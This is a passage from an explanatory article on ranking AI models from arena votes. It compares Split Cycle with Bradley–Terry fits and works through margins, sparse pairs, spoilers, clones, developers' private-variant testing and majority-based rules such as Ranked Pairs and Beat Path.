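A designer could choose a rule that responds sensibly to every possible arena vote but violates the axioms on full rankings, which arena visitors never submit. The uniqueness theorem doesn't exclude such a rule, because it covers only rules defined for every collection of ballots. It shows that Split Cycle is a principled way to read an arena's margin graph, but a leaderboard could still reasonably use another rule.

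The converted votes also don't show which opinions belong to the same person. The two populations that Haghtalab and colleagues describe, one split 60 to 40 between opposite rankings and the other mixed, have identical pairwise results. The researchers tell them apart using a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model not on the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list.

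In the split population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three fail the test. In the mixed population, nobody prefers an outside model to all three, so the same list passes. Checking the condition requires several answers from the same person, and the number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to k. No rule that starts from the margin graph can make this check, even if someone first converts the votes into ballots.

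### Which victory is the weakest?

Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in each cycle, so it needs a measure of strength. When every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, the usual measures (margin, votes for the winning side and win rate) put the victories in the same order, because each pair has the same number of votes.

The number of battles on an arena differs from pair to pair, so measures of how strongly one model beats another can disagree. Suppose A beats B by 550 votes to 450, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 130 to 70, with no tie votes.

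| Victory | Margin | Winning votes | Win rate | Margin ÷ √battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100 | 550 | 55% | 3.16 |
| B over C | 20 | 60 | 60% | 2.00 |
| C over A | 60 | 130 | 65% | 4.24 |
| **Weakest victory** | B over C | B over C | A over B | B over C |
| **Undefeated model** | C | C | B | C |

Holliday and Pacuit use margins. A similar rule that Steve Eppley posted in 2000 uses winning votes, which count only the votes for the winning side. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* treats the margin and the ratio of votes for and against as two natural measures of one candidate's advantage over another. The ratio ranks victories in the same order as the win rate, as long as both sides have some votes.

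The paper also shows how differently margins and ratios can rank results when many voters are indifferent. A 70 to 30 result has a larger margin but a smaller ratio than an 8 to 2 result with 90 voters indifferent. In a more extreme case, one voter prefers x to y and the other 99 are indifferent. The paper's ratio measure ranks this as a stronger advantage for x than a 99 to 1 result.

Raw margins are a poor fit for an arena because the site decides how many battles each pair gets. If Arena had given B and C 1,000 battles instead of 100 and B had still won 60% of them, B's margin over C would be 200, C's victory over A would be the weakest, and A would win. If C and A had also met 1,000 times at the same 65%, C's margin over A would be 300 and B would win. The same preferences can make A, B or C the winner, depending only on how often each pair meets.

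Measuring the strength of a win by winning votes has the same problem, but worse. A 510 to 490 result has more winning votes than a 90 to 10 result, so a win in a heavily sampled pair looks strong even when people barely prefer one model to the other.

Dividing the margin by the square root of the number of battles gives a standard test statistic. If voters chose at random, the margin would typically differ from zero by about that square root, so a larger statistic means a victory is harder to explain by chance. It helps identify doubtful victories, but it doesn't measure how many people prefer one model to the other. It also still depends on the sampling, since quadrupling the number of battles at the same win rate doubles it.

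The win rate is the best of these measures for an arena, because it estimates a preference among voters that doesn't depend on how often the site pairs the two models. But it is unreliable when there are few battles. A model that wins its only battle against another has a win rate of 100%, so that single vote would count as the strongest possible victory. Even in the example, B's win depends on treating 60% of 100 battles as stronger than 55% of 1,000. That gap of five percentage points is only about one standard error, so the votes do not establish which victory is weaker. The remedy is to collect more battles or report the uncertainty, rather than switch to a measure that depends on the sampling.

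The theorem applies only after someone has decided how many ballots each vote should produce, so it does not by itself settle the matter in favour of margins. If we copy each vote between B and C ten times and each vote between C and A five times before converting the votes to ballots, the margins become 100, 200 and 300, and Split Cycle chooses B, as it does with win rates.

LMArena already makes a similar choice when it reweights battles in its Bradley–Terry fit, which it presents as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. If Split Cycle used the same weights, its margins would follow the same order as the win rates, setting aside whether tie votes count as battles. A comparison of the two methods would then reflect differences in their rules, not in how they weight the data.

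### Pairs that never meet

Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November, which makes 90,951 pairs and an average of about 102 votes per pair. The votes are far from evenly spread, because the site shows some pairs more often than others, and two models that were never on the site at the same time have no votes between them.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how thin arena data can be. It starts with 57,477 battles among 64 models, which could form 2,016 pairs. It removes tie votes, keeps only the pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and then keeps the largest group of models that these pairs connect. That leaves 32 models, with 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes, about a quarter of the original battles.

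A pair without votes has a margin of zero, so neither model has a victory and neither can defeat the other. This is formally consistent with the theory. Ding and colleagues allow ties on ballots partly because voters may not know enough to compare every pair of candidates, so a tie can mean ignorance instead of indifference. But a voter in an election decides which comparisons to leave out, whereas on Arena this depends on the site's sampling and the models' release dates.

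Suppose A beats B by 700 votes to 300, C beats B by 510 to 490, and A has never met C. Split Cycle leaves both A and C undefeated. Bradley–Terry compares A and C through their shared opponent, B. A's score is 0.85 above B's and C's is 0.04 above B's, so the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time and ranks A first.

This difference matters more for new models. Under Split Cycle, a model with no battles is undefeated, and so is a model whose only battle was a win over the weakest model on the site. A leaderboard that listed every undefeated model as a winner would rank these models equal to the best one.

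Missing pairs can remove defeats, but they can also produce defeats that later votes overturn. In the earlier example, suppose A has beaten B and B has beaten C, but C and A have not yet met. There is no cycle, so both victories count as defeats and A is the only winner. Once C beats A by 130 to 70, the three results form a cycle, which cancels an earlier defeat, and A is no longer the winner under any measure in the table.

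Bradley–Terry avoids these gaps by assuming that each model has one score that applies against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on Arena votes and finds that it fails in a way related to how similar two models' answers are. Similarity changes the scale of the comparison, so the same score difference can mean different win probabilities for different pairs. A prediction about A and C based on their results against B can therefore be wrong even when both of those results are precise.

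Neither method can replace the missing battles, but a site could collect many of them. Collecting 1,000 votes on every pair of 50 leading models would take 1,225,000 votes, or about 13% of the number on Arena's text leaderboard. Until a site has such data, Split Cycle is easier to defend on a well-sampled group of models than on the whole list, while Bradley–Terry can provisionally rank a new model after a few battles.

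### Who is the electorate?

In most elections, only registered people may vote, and the same voters can judge every pair of candidates. On Arena, anyone can vote, and the voting public changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied a log of battles from April 2023 to August 2024 that identifies voters only by a code derived from a network address. This code can be used to track voters only roughly, since people may use several addresses or share one with others.

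*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) treats each vote as a separate user because its dataset of about 89,000 votes on 52 models has no voter identities. The most workable definition of an arena's electorate is probably this kind of collection of battles, each combining a person, a prompt and a moment. Under this definition, a person who votes 50 times counts as 50 voters.

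The collection of arena votes has no natural boundary, and its make-up affects which model wins. Suppose that English speakers prefer model A to model B by 60% to 40%, and everyone else prefers B by 70% to 30%. A wins with 54% if English speakers cast 80% of the votes, but loses with 45% if they cast half.

Moondra and colleagues found large differences in rankings between languages. The top five models in their overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when only votes from one language family were counted. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last of the 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this movement must be noise, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model. Still, grouping votes by language spread the models' scores much further apart than grouping them at random did.

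Moondra and colleagues also point out that most decisive votes are offset by an opposite vote on the same pair. This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups than it sounds, because even if all voters were alike and each chose A with a probability of 60%, about 80 of every 100 votes would be offset.

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed fixed, so any change had to come from the voters, the prompts or the site. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole sample and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pair. It also rose among returning voters, by 1.90 points a month across 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

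This is reassuring for both Bradley–Terry and Split Cycle, since both depend mainly on which answer people prefer. Raw margins can still shrink, because the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones. Suppose 15% of battles are ties and the stronger model wins 60% of the decisive votes. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of battles, as it did in 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the margin per 1,000 battles falls from 139 to about 123, even though the win rate among decisive votes stays at 60%.

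A deeper problem is that different users can vote on different pairs. Suppose half of all users rank three models A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If the first half judges A against B and B against C, while the second half judges C against A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is a majority cycle. Yet no user has cyclic preferences, and if everyone judged every pair, all three contests would be tied. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes the related point that pooling votes across prompts and people can itself create cyclic patterns.

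The changing pool of models makes such mismatches likely. Arena recorded additions to its leaderboards on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026. Chen and colleagues note that the site changes its sampling weights when it adds or retires models. Battles between two old models may therefore come mostly from 2024, while battles between one of them and a new model may come mostly from 2026.

New models also weaken one of the main arguments for Split Cycle. Under this rule, a winner still wins after a new candidate that it beats enters, but the proof assumes that the margins among the old candidates stay the same, as they do when voters add a candidate to their existing rankings. On Arena, a new model takes battles that other pairs would have had, so future margins among the old models can grow at different speeds. If Split Cycle used raw margins, a new model that loses to the winner could still change the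 result by changing how often the old models are paired. Win rates avoid this systematic effect, although fewer battles would still make them less precise.

A site could reduce these problems by fixing the period, the list of models, and the mix of languages and prompt types before it counts the votes. This would define an electorate, but the site would be choosing it, and a different mix could produce a different winner.

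### Has anyone run Split Cycle on arena votes?

As of December 2026, no known published study applies Split Cycle to arena votes. The closest is *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies related election rules to 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models. It counts the votes for each pair of models, so it does not need a full ranking from each voter.

One of the study's rules is Copeland, which gives a model one point for each model it beats and half a point for each zero margin. Ranked Pairs goes through the victories from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. The Schulze method, also known as Beat Path, compares the strongest paths between models. The study measures strength by margins for Ranked Pairs and by winning votes for Schulze, but the two rules put all 20 models in the same order. Copeland gives the same order,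 except that it ties two models near the bottom. The results mostly agree with Arena's Elo ratings.

The Copeland scores also determine part of the Split Cycle result. GPT-4 scored 19, so it beat all 19 other models. Claude-v1 scored 18, so it beat every other model except GPT-4. The next three models, Claude-instant-v1, Guanaco-33b and GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 17, 16 and 15, so each of them beat every model below it. None of these five can belong to a cycle. Split Cycle would therefore have kept all their victories under any of the measures above, and GPT-4 would have been the only winner.

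Further down, four scores end in a half, so at least two pairs had a margin of zero. Copeland treats a pair with evenly split votes the same as a pair that was never compared, so its scores cannot show which happened.

Other studies apply election rules to data that did not come from votes. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks AI models from 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The pairwise results contain no cycles, and Elo, Copeland and Ranked Pairs all give the same order. Split Cycle would also keep every victory in these results.

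*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats the questions of a benchmark as the voters. Each model attempts every question several times, and in each pair of models, a question counts as a vote for the one with more correct answers. Each question therefore gives a real ballot that ranks all the models by their number of correct answers, with ties allowed. Every pair of models is compared on the same questions, so the theorem applies without stand-in ballots. With only one attempt per question, the margin between two models is the difference in their numbers of correct answers, and cycles are impossible. With several attempts, a model can win on a majority of questions but have fewer correct answers in total, and cycles can occur.

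## When do Split Cycle and Bradley–Terry rank models differently?

If voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and cast enough votes, the two methods would agree. Each model would have a majority over every model with a lower score, so there would be no cycles and Split Cycle's victories would match the scores. Real voters depart from the formula, and the methods can then disagree because they use the votes differently. Split Cycle starts from which model won each pairing and uses the margins only to resolve cycles. When all pairs have equal weight, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins.

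### Why total wins decide the Bradley–Terry order

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If A had won more battles than predicted, raising its score slightly would make the recorded votes more probable, and if it had won fewer, lowering its score slightly would do the same.

Suppose the fit gives A a higher score than B, and every pair has had n battles. A's predicted number of wins is

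n × [P(A beats B) + P(A beats C) + P(A beats D) + …].

A has a better predicted chance of winning than B against C, D and every other shared opponent. When A and B face each other, A's predicted chance is above one half and B's is below. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more actual wins. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) give a proof along these lines in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* and warn that the result can fail when some pairs have more battles than others. Some pairs do have more battles on Arena, but the site weights battles to even out the pairs. With that weighting, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rate against the others, provided every pair has met.

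When every team plays every other equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the teams in the same order as a league table, a fact that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls "familiar". This can also hold when votes include ties. In Roger Davidson's 1970 version of the model, balanced comparisons produce the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, as Yan (2014) notes in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*.

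Voting theorists call the total-wins order the Borda count. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so a candidate's score is its total number of pairwise wins across all voters and opponents. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit aggregates differing preferences by Borda count, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results.

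Total wins leave out everything about whom a model beat. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a simple way to see this. Take three battles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverse all three results. Each model loses one win and gains another, so the Bradley–Terry fit stays the same. Doing this 90 times to the earlier three-model cycle gives a different set of majorities:

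| Pair | Original votes | After the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 600–400 | 510–490 |
| B against C | 550–450 | 460–540 |
| C against A | 520–480 | 430–570 |

In both columns, A has 1,080 wins, B has 950 and C has 970, so Bradley–Terry ranks them A, C, B. That order agrees with every majority preference in the second column, which has no cycle. In the first column, most voters prefer B to C, and B defeats C under Split Cycle.

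The fit puts C only about five points above B on the Elo scale, and a difference of 20 wins could easily arise by chance. The direct result is much harder to explain by chance, since 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would split 550 to 450 or wider only about once in 600 attempts.

### A disagreement without a cycle

The methods can also choose different winners when there is no cycle to resolve. Suppose three models meet in pairs, with 1,000 votes per pair and no tie votes:

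| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 520–480 |
| A against C | 520–480 |
| B against C | 900–100 |

A beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only winner under Split Cycle. But B has 1,380 wins in total, compared with 1,040 for A and 580 for C, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. The fitted scores put B about 85 Elo points above A and predict that B would beat A 62% of the time, although A won 52% of their battles. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct this prediction.

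Consistent voters could produce these results. Suppose 420 people rank the models A, B, C, another 480 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 100 rank them A, C, B. A is the favourite of 520 people and the last choice of the other 480, while only 100 people rank B last. Someone who wants the majority's favourite will choose A, but someone who wants a model that few people rank last has a good reason to choose B.

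On a long leaderboard, small differences against other models can put B above A in a Bradley–Terry ranking even though A beats B. With 50 models and 1,000 votes per pair, a 520–480 victory over B gives A a 40-win lead. If B wins one more battle than A against each of the other 48 models, B finishes eight wins ahead.

When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, a Condorcet winner can't finish last under Bradley–Terry, because it wins more than half of its battles and so has an above-average win total. By the same reasoning, a model that loses to every rival can't finish first.

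### Spoilers and clones

Without C, the example has only the contest between A and B. A won that contest, and Bradley–Terry puts it about 14 points ahead. Including C puts B ahead of A in the Bradley–Terry ranking, even though C loses to both.

Adding copies of C makes the effect larger. The next table assumes that each copy gets the same results as C against A and B, and the copies split their votes evenly with one another.

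| Copies of C | A's wins | B's wins | B's lead in Elo points | Predicted chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 480 | −14 | 48% |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,380 | 85 | 62% |
| 2 | 1,560 | 2,280 | 143 | 69% |
| 5 | 3,120 | 4,980 | 229 | 79% |

The votes between A and B are the same in every row. Under Split Cycle, A defeats B in every row too.

Holliday and Pacuit divide stability for winners, the condition behind Split Cycle, into two parts. Both apply when x would win without y and beats y head-to-head. Immunity to spoilers requires that x and y not both lose once y joins, and immunity to stealers requires that y not take the win from x. Here A wins without C and beats C head-to-head, but both lose under Bradley–Terry once C joins, so C is a spoiler.

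The definition depends on the majority between x and y. In the three-model cycle, C would beat A if they were the only two models, but adding B makes A the Split Cycle winner. B is not a spoiler by this definition, because most voters prefer B to C and so have a direct complaint against C.

A group of candidates are clones, or near-duplicates, if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Independence of clones requires that removing one clone not change whether an outsider wins. Bradley–Terry violates this condition. Suppose B beats C by only 550 to 450. With one C, A leads B by 1,040 total wins to 1,030. Adding a second copy of C puts B ahead by 1,580 to 1,560.

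Split Cycle avoids the problem because a copy has the same margins against outsiders as the original. Any majority path through a copy is no stronger than a path through the original, so adding copies cannot cancel a defeat between two outsiders.

Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones but still allows spoilers. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, it elected a Democrat. The Republican Nick Begich would have won if his fellow Republican Sarah Palin had not run, and most voters preferred Begich to Palin.

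### Developers with many variants

A company that trains an AI model usually ends up with several versions it could release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how companies used the site to choose among them. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In battles collected between January and March 2025, the team identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of all the versions they tested.

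Choosing the best score creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good, because the best score probably went to a variant that got lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

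How much a company can gain this way is disputed. The paper's summary of findings reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated variants' scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

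The overlapping intervals show that the copies' scores were consistent with equal quality, but picking the higher score still gives an advantage. If the intervals of about 21 points either way are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high on average. Larger gains require variants that differ in quality, and LMArena considers finding the best of those a benefit of testing.

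The two sides also disagree about access to testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit variants if there was capacity.

No aggregation rule can correct for selective disclosure, because the rule receives votes only on the version that the company published. If those votes include the lucky ones that led the company to select that version, they raise its margins under Split Cycle as well as its Bradley–Terry score. The remedies address which data the site counts and publishes. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena announced that it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested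 more than ten models in parallel.

Publicly listed variants raise a different problem, because they can affect other companies' ranks. Hays and colleagues distinguish two effects of entering a copy of a model. The "lottery ticket" effect is the extra chance that one copy will be lucky. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%. The "new competitor" effect is the change in everyone's fitted scores when another opponent joins.

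In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, a single copy raised the best rank of some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair, and they mostly disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

When voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as these simulations assume, the new-competitor effect is small if there are many models and votes. The example with A, B and C is more serious because its votes don't fit the formula, so the effect of adding C remains however many people vote. Split Cycle prevents the distortion in that example. It doesn't prevent the lottery-ticket effect, because its guarantees apply only when copies have identical margins. If A and C are equally good, C has about a 50% chance of winning their head-to-head count, but the chance that at least one of two copies of C beats A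 is about 75%.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that reduces the effect of luck and works with Bradley–Terry scores. Each company must rank its own models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its company ranked above it. If Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1052 above the copy that scored 1069, the second score would have been lowered to 1052. In their simulations, the rule almost eliminated the gains from copying. A company could still get around it by entering copies one after another and revising its ranking after each result.

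Retiring models can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models with a changing mix of tasks, the other three models ranked in a different order when model D was retired halfway through than when it was kept throughout. Under Split Cycle, D's outdated results would still count against its former opponents, but they could affect a contest between two other models only through a cycle that includes D.

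### The case for Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry uses the size of every win. In the example without a cycle, B wins 69% of all its battles and A wins 52%. Someone who might otherwise use any of the listed models may care more about this overall win rate than about one close contest. Split Cycle counts a 900–100 win and a 510–490 win equally as defeats when neither is part of a cycle. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call this loss of information the main disadvantage of voting methods.

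If the Bradley–Terry formula is close to correct, using results against other opponents also makes a comparison between two models much more precise. Suppose 50 models are about equally strong and each pair has 100 battles. The estimated gap between two models has a standard error of about 35 Elo points if it is based only on their direct battles, but about 7 points if it comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to all the battles. Pooling results also lets the method predict battles between models that have never met, which is useful for new models.

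The accuracy of Bradley–Terry's predictions depends on how well its formula fits the data, and adding copies of a model can make them less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The fitted scores put A's chance of beating C at about 78% with one copy of B and about 63% with ten.

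Sparse data can also leave Bradley–Terry without finite scores. These exist only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. An undefeated model breaks this condition, and raising its score always improves the fit to the votes. One remedy is to add a small fraction of a win to each side of every pair, but Yan gives a four-player example in which adding 0.1 and adding 0.5 produce different rankings. Adding the fraction only to pairs that had met gave the same order for all six values he tried.

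Tests of ranking methods on incomplete data give Bradley–Terry qualified support. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) simulated tournaments of four-player games among 20 players of known skill. When they chose the players for each game at random, Elo scores fitted to all the results recovered the true order about as well as the best methods. When they matched players of similar skill, as Arena tends to do, Elo did worse, and the majority-based rule Ranked Pairs came closer to the true order. In real results from the board game Diplomacy, Elo and Copeland predicted new games equally well.

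### The case for majorities

Many people consult a leaderboard to choose between two particular models. If 1,000 people have compared A and B on suitable prompts and 520 prefer A, their votes are direct evidence for that choice. Bradley–Terry can still rank B above A because of how the two models did against C, which the reader may not intend to use. The list of other models is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on which models companies enter and the site retires.

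Small differences in results against weaker models are most likely to reorder the top of the leaderboard when the leading models are closely matched. Hays and colleagues report that the first-placed model on Arena in early 2026 beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

The conflict can arise with only five votes. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, two people rank three models A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the other models by three votes to two, but Elo puts A first because A has seven pairwise wins, while C has six and B has two.

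Theoretical work on training AI models shows that this is a general feature of such fits. Developers often use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests these fits against pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if there is one. Bradley–Terry fails this condition in the example without a cycle, where the majorities give A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C.

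Ritesh Noothigattu and others had earlier found such failures by giving some pairs more comparisons than others. Ge and colleagues show that they also occur when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Their main result covers reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Fitting such a model can even violate unanimity, by ranking an answer above one that every voter prefers to it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) considers two possible remedies, more flexible scoring formulas and more evenly spread comparisons. Formulas that are polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both unanimity and majority consistency. For weighted sums, evenly spread comparisons restore unanimity under certain assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail.

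A leaderboard differs from these reward models because each AI model's score can vary freely. When every voter ranks all the models and every pair is compared equally often, the fit therefore gives the same ranking as a Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences but can overrule majorities. The theorems do not establish whether it should. Someone who prefers B as a broadly acceptable compromise will reject majority consistency as a requirement, while someone who thinks C should not affect the ranking of A and B will accept it.

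### Soft Condorcet Optimization and clone-invariant ratings

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each model one score, as Bradley–Terry does, but penalises disagreement with the votes differently. It aims for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences, as does an older voting rule called Kemeny–Young. In the example without a cycle, the order A, B, C contradicts 1,060 votes and B, A, C contradicts 1,100, so A comes first.

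Counting contradictions gives sudden jumps that are hard to optimise, so Lanctot and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve. If a voter prefers x to y, the penalty is

1 / (1 + e^((s(x) − s(y))/τ)),

where τ controls how steep the curve is. The penalty approaches zero when x's score is far above y's and never exceeds one. In a Bradley–Terry fit, by contrast, the penalty for contradicting a vote keeps growing as the gap widens.

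Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest permitted score at the best solution. More votes favour it than oppose it in every pair, so raising its score always reduces the total penalty. The best solution can be hard to find because the penalty can have several low points. On collections of real rankings with a Condorcet winner, their standard search ranked that winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, depending on the number of candidates, and in 56% of cases with more than 500. A variant that uses an easier curve to optimise ranks A first in the five-vote example, as Elo does. The scores only order the models, so they don't replace Bradley–Terry's predicted win rates.

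*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) keeps a form of the Bradley–Terry fit but gives less weight to alternatives that closely resemble others, so five copies of C would together count about as much as one. B would still finish ahead of A because a single C is enough to reverse their order, which shows that a method can resist clones and still be vulnerable to spoilers.

Maximal lotteries satisfy independence of clones and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. The rule gives each model a probability of being chosen at random, such that no other set of probabilities has a positive expected margin against it. In the original three-model cycle, C is the most likely choice at 59%, followed by A at 29% and B at 12%, although both Split Cycle and Bradley–Terry put A first.

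Nash averaging, a related method from game theory, rates each model by its average result against such a mixture. This can hide clear differences between lower-ranked models. In the example without a cycle, the mixture consists only of A. B and C both lose to A by 520 to 480, so they get equal ratings even though B beats C by 900 to 100.

Marris and colleagues extend clone invariance to games with more than two players. Their deviation ratings can treat an arena as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the prompt. The method finds a joint plan under which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed choice. A model's rating is the change in payoff from always choosing that model instead of following the plan, and the method makes the largest such gains as small as possible. Adding exact copies of a model or a prompt doesn't change the ratings.

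That protects the ranking from someone who submits the same favourable prompt thousands of times, but it also gives no extra weight to common kinds of request. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* rejects invariance to copied tasks because an evaluator may want to give more weight to important tasks.

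## How can Split Cycle produce a full leaderboard?

A leaderboard ranks every model from first to last, but Split Cycle only determines which models defeat which others and which remain undefeated. That is enough for an election, where a tiebreaker can pick one winner from the undefeated candidates. A leaderboard also has to rank the models below the top, and the defeats often don't fully determine their order.

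### Why "neither defeats the other" is not a tie

Suppose four AI models meet in pairs, with 1,000 votes per pair and no tie votes.

| Victory | Votes | Margin | Under Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 600–400 | 200 | Defeat |
| C over D | 570–430 | 140 | Defeat |
| B over D | 550–450 | 100 | Defeat |
| D over A | 530–470 | 60 | Discarded |
| B over C | 520–480 | 40 | Defeat |
| A over B | 510–490 | 20 | Discarded |

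There are three majority cycles. D's victory over A is the weakest in the cycle A, C, D. A's victory over B is the weakest in both the cycle A, B, D and the cycle A, B, C, D. Split Cycle discards these two victories, which leaves A and B undefeated.

Giving two models the same rank whenever neither defeats the other can tie a model with one it defeats. In the example, A would share a rank with both B and D, so B and D would also share a rank, even though B defeats D. A and D aren't equal either, since D won more of their battles, but Split Cycle doesn't count that win as a defeat because of a cycle.

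The defeats are not transitive either, since A defeats C and C defeats D, but A does not defeat D. Holliday and Pacuit compare this with a sports tournament, where the champion need not have beaten every eliminated team. A full leaderboard therefore needs a further step.

### Tiers

A site could put the undefeated models in the top tier, remove them, put the models that are now undefeated in the next tier, and so on. This puts A and B in the first tier, C in the second, and D in the third. A model's tier depends on the longest chain of defeats above it. D is third because A defeats C and C defeats D.

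The site has to decide whether to keep the original defeats or run Split Cycle again after each removal. Removing models can break cycles but cannot create them, so running the rule again can only add defeats. For example, if a cycle through the top model had cancelled X's victory over Y, that victory might count once the top model was removed.

One could also build the tiers from the bottom, starting with the models that defeat nobody. This produces the same tiers in the example, but it would put a new model with no battles in the bottom tier, while building from the top would put it in the top tier.

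Tiers show where Split Cycle leaves the order open, but readers could easily infer too much from them. A model can be in a higher tier than one that beat it. A is two tiers above D, even though D beat A by 530 votes to 470. A gap of two tiers also doesn't mean that the models are far apart in quality.

### Orders that respect every defeat

The site can also list the models in any order that puts each one below every model that defeats it. Such an order always exists because the defeats contain no cycle. To build one, the site lists an undefeated model first, removes it from consideration, and repeats the process with the remaining models.

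The example allows two orders: A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D. Other cases allow many more. If ten models form a single symmetrical cycle and tie in all their other contests, none defeats another, so all 3,628,800 orders are possible.

The site therefore needs a tiebreaker. It could use Bradley–Terry scores, choosing the highest-scoring available model at each step. A has 1,580 total wins and B has 1,560, so A would come first. Unlike a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, this list could never put a model above one that defeats it.

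But the tiebreaker brings back some of Bradley–Terry's weaknesses. If a company entered an exact copy of D, A would gain 470 wins and B would gain 550. B would then take first place, 2,110 wins to 2,050, even though the copy had changed none of the defeats among the original models. Holliday and Pacuit suggest a random draw or a runoff between the undefeated candidates. On an arena, a runoff could mean collecting more battles between A and B.

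### Three more decisive rules

Some election rules determine more of the ranking than Split Cycle does. Ranked Pairs, Beat Path (also called the Schulze method) and Stable Voting all choose their winners from Split Cycle's undefeated candidates.

**Ranked Pairs**, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, works as follows:

1. Sort the victories from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Accept each victory unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. If it would, rank the two candidates the other way round.

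Ranked Pairs accepts A over C, C over D and B over D. It rejects D over A, because the first two results already place A above D. It then accepts B over C and A over B, which gives the order A, B, C, D. Every Ranked Pairs ranking respects all the Split Cycle defeats, so the rule can be seen as one way of extending those defeats to a full ranking.

**Beat Path**, developed by Markus Schulze, compares chains of victories:

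1. For every pair x and y, find the strongest path from x to y and the strongest path from y to x. A path is as strong as its smallest margin.
2. Rank x above y if the path from x to y is stronger.

The only path from A to B is the direct victory, with a strength of 20. The strongest path from B to A runs through D, with margins of 100 and 60, so its strength is 60. Beat Path therefore ranks B above A, and the full order is B, A, C, D. This order also respects every Split Cycle defeat, because in a defeat the direct victory is stronger than any path back.

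Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, propose a rule that looks at what happens when a candidate leaves the race:

1. If only one candidate is undefeated under Split Cycle, that candidate wins.
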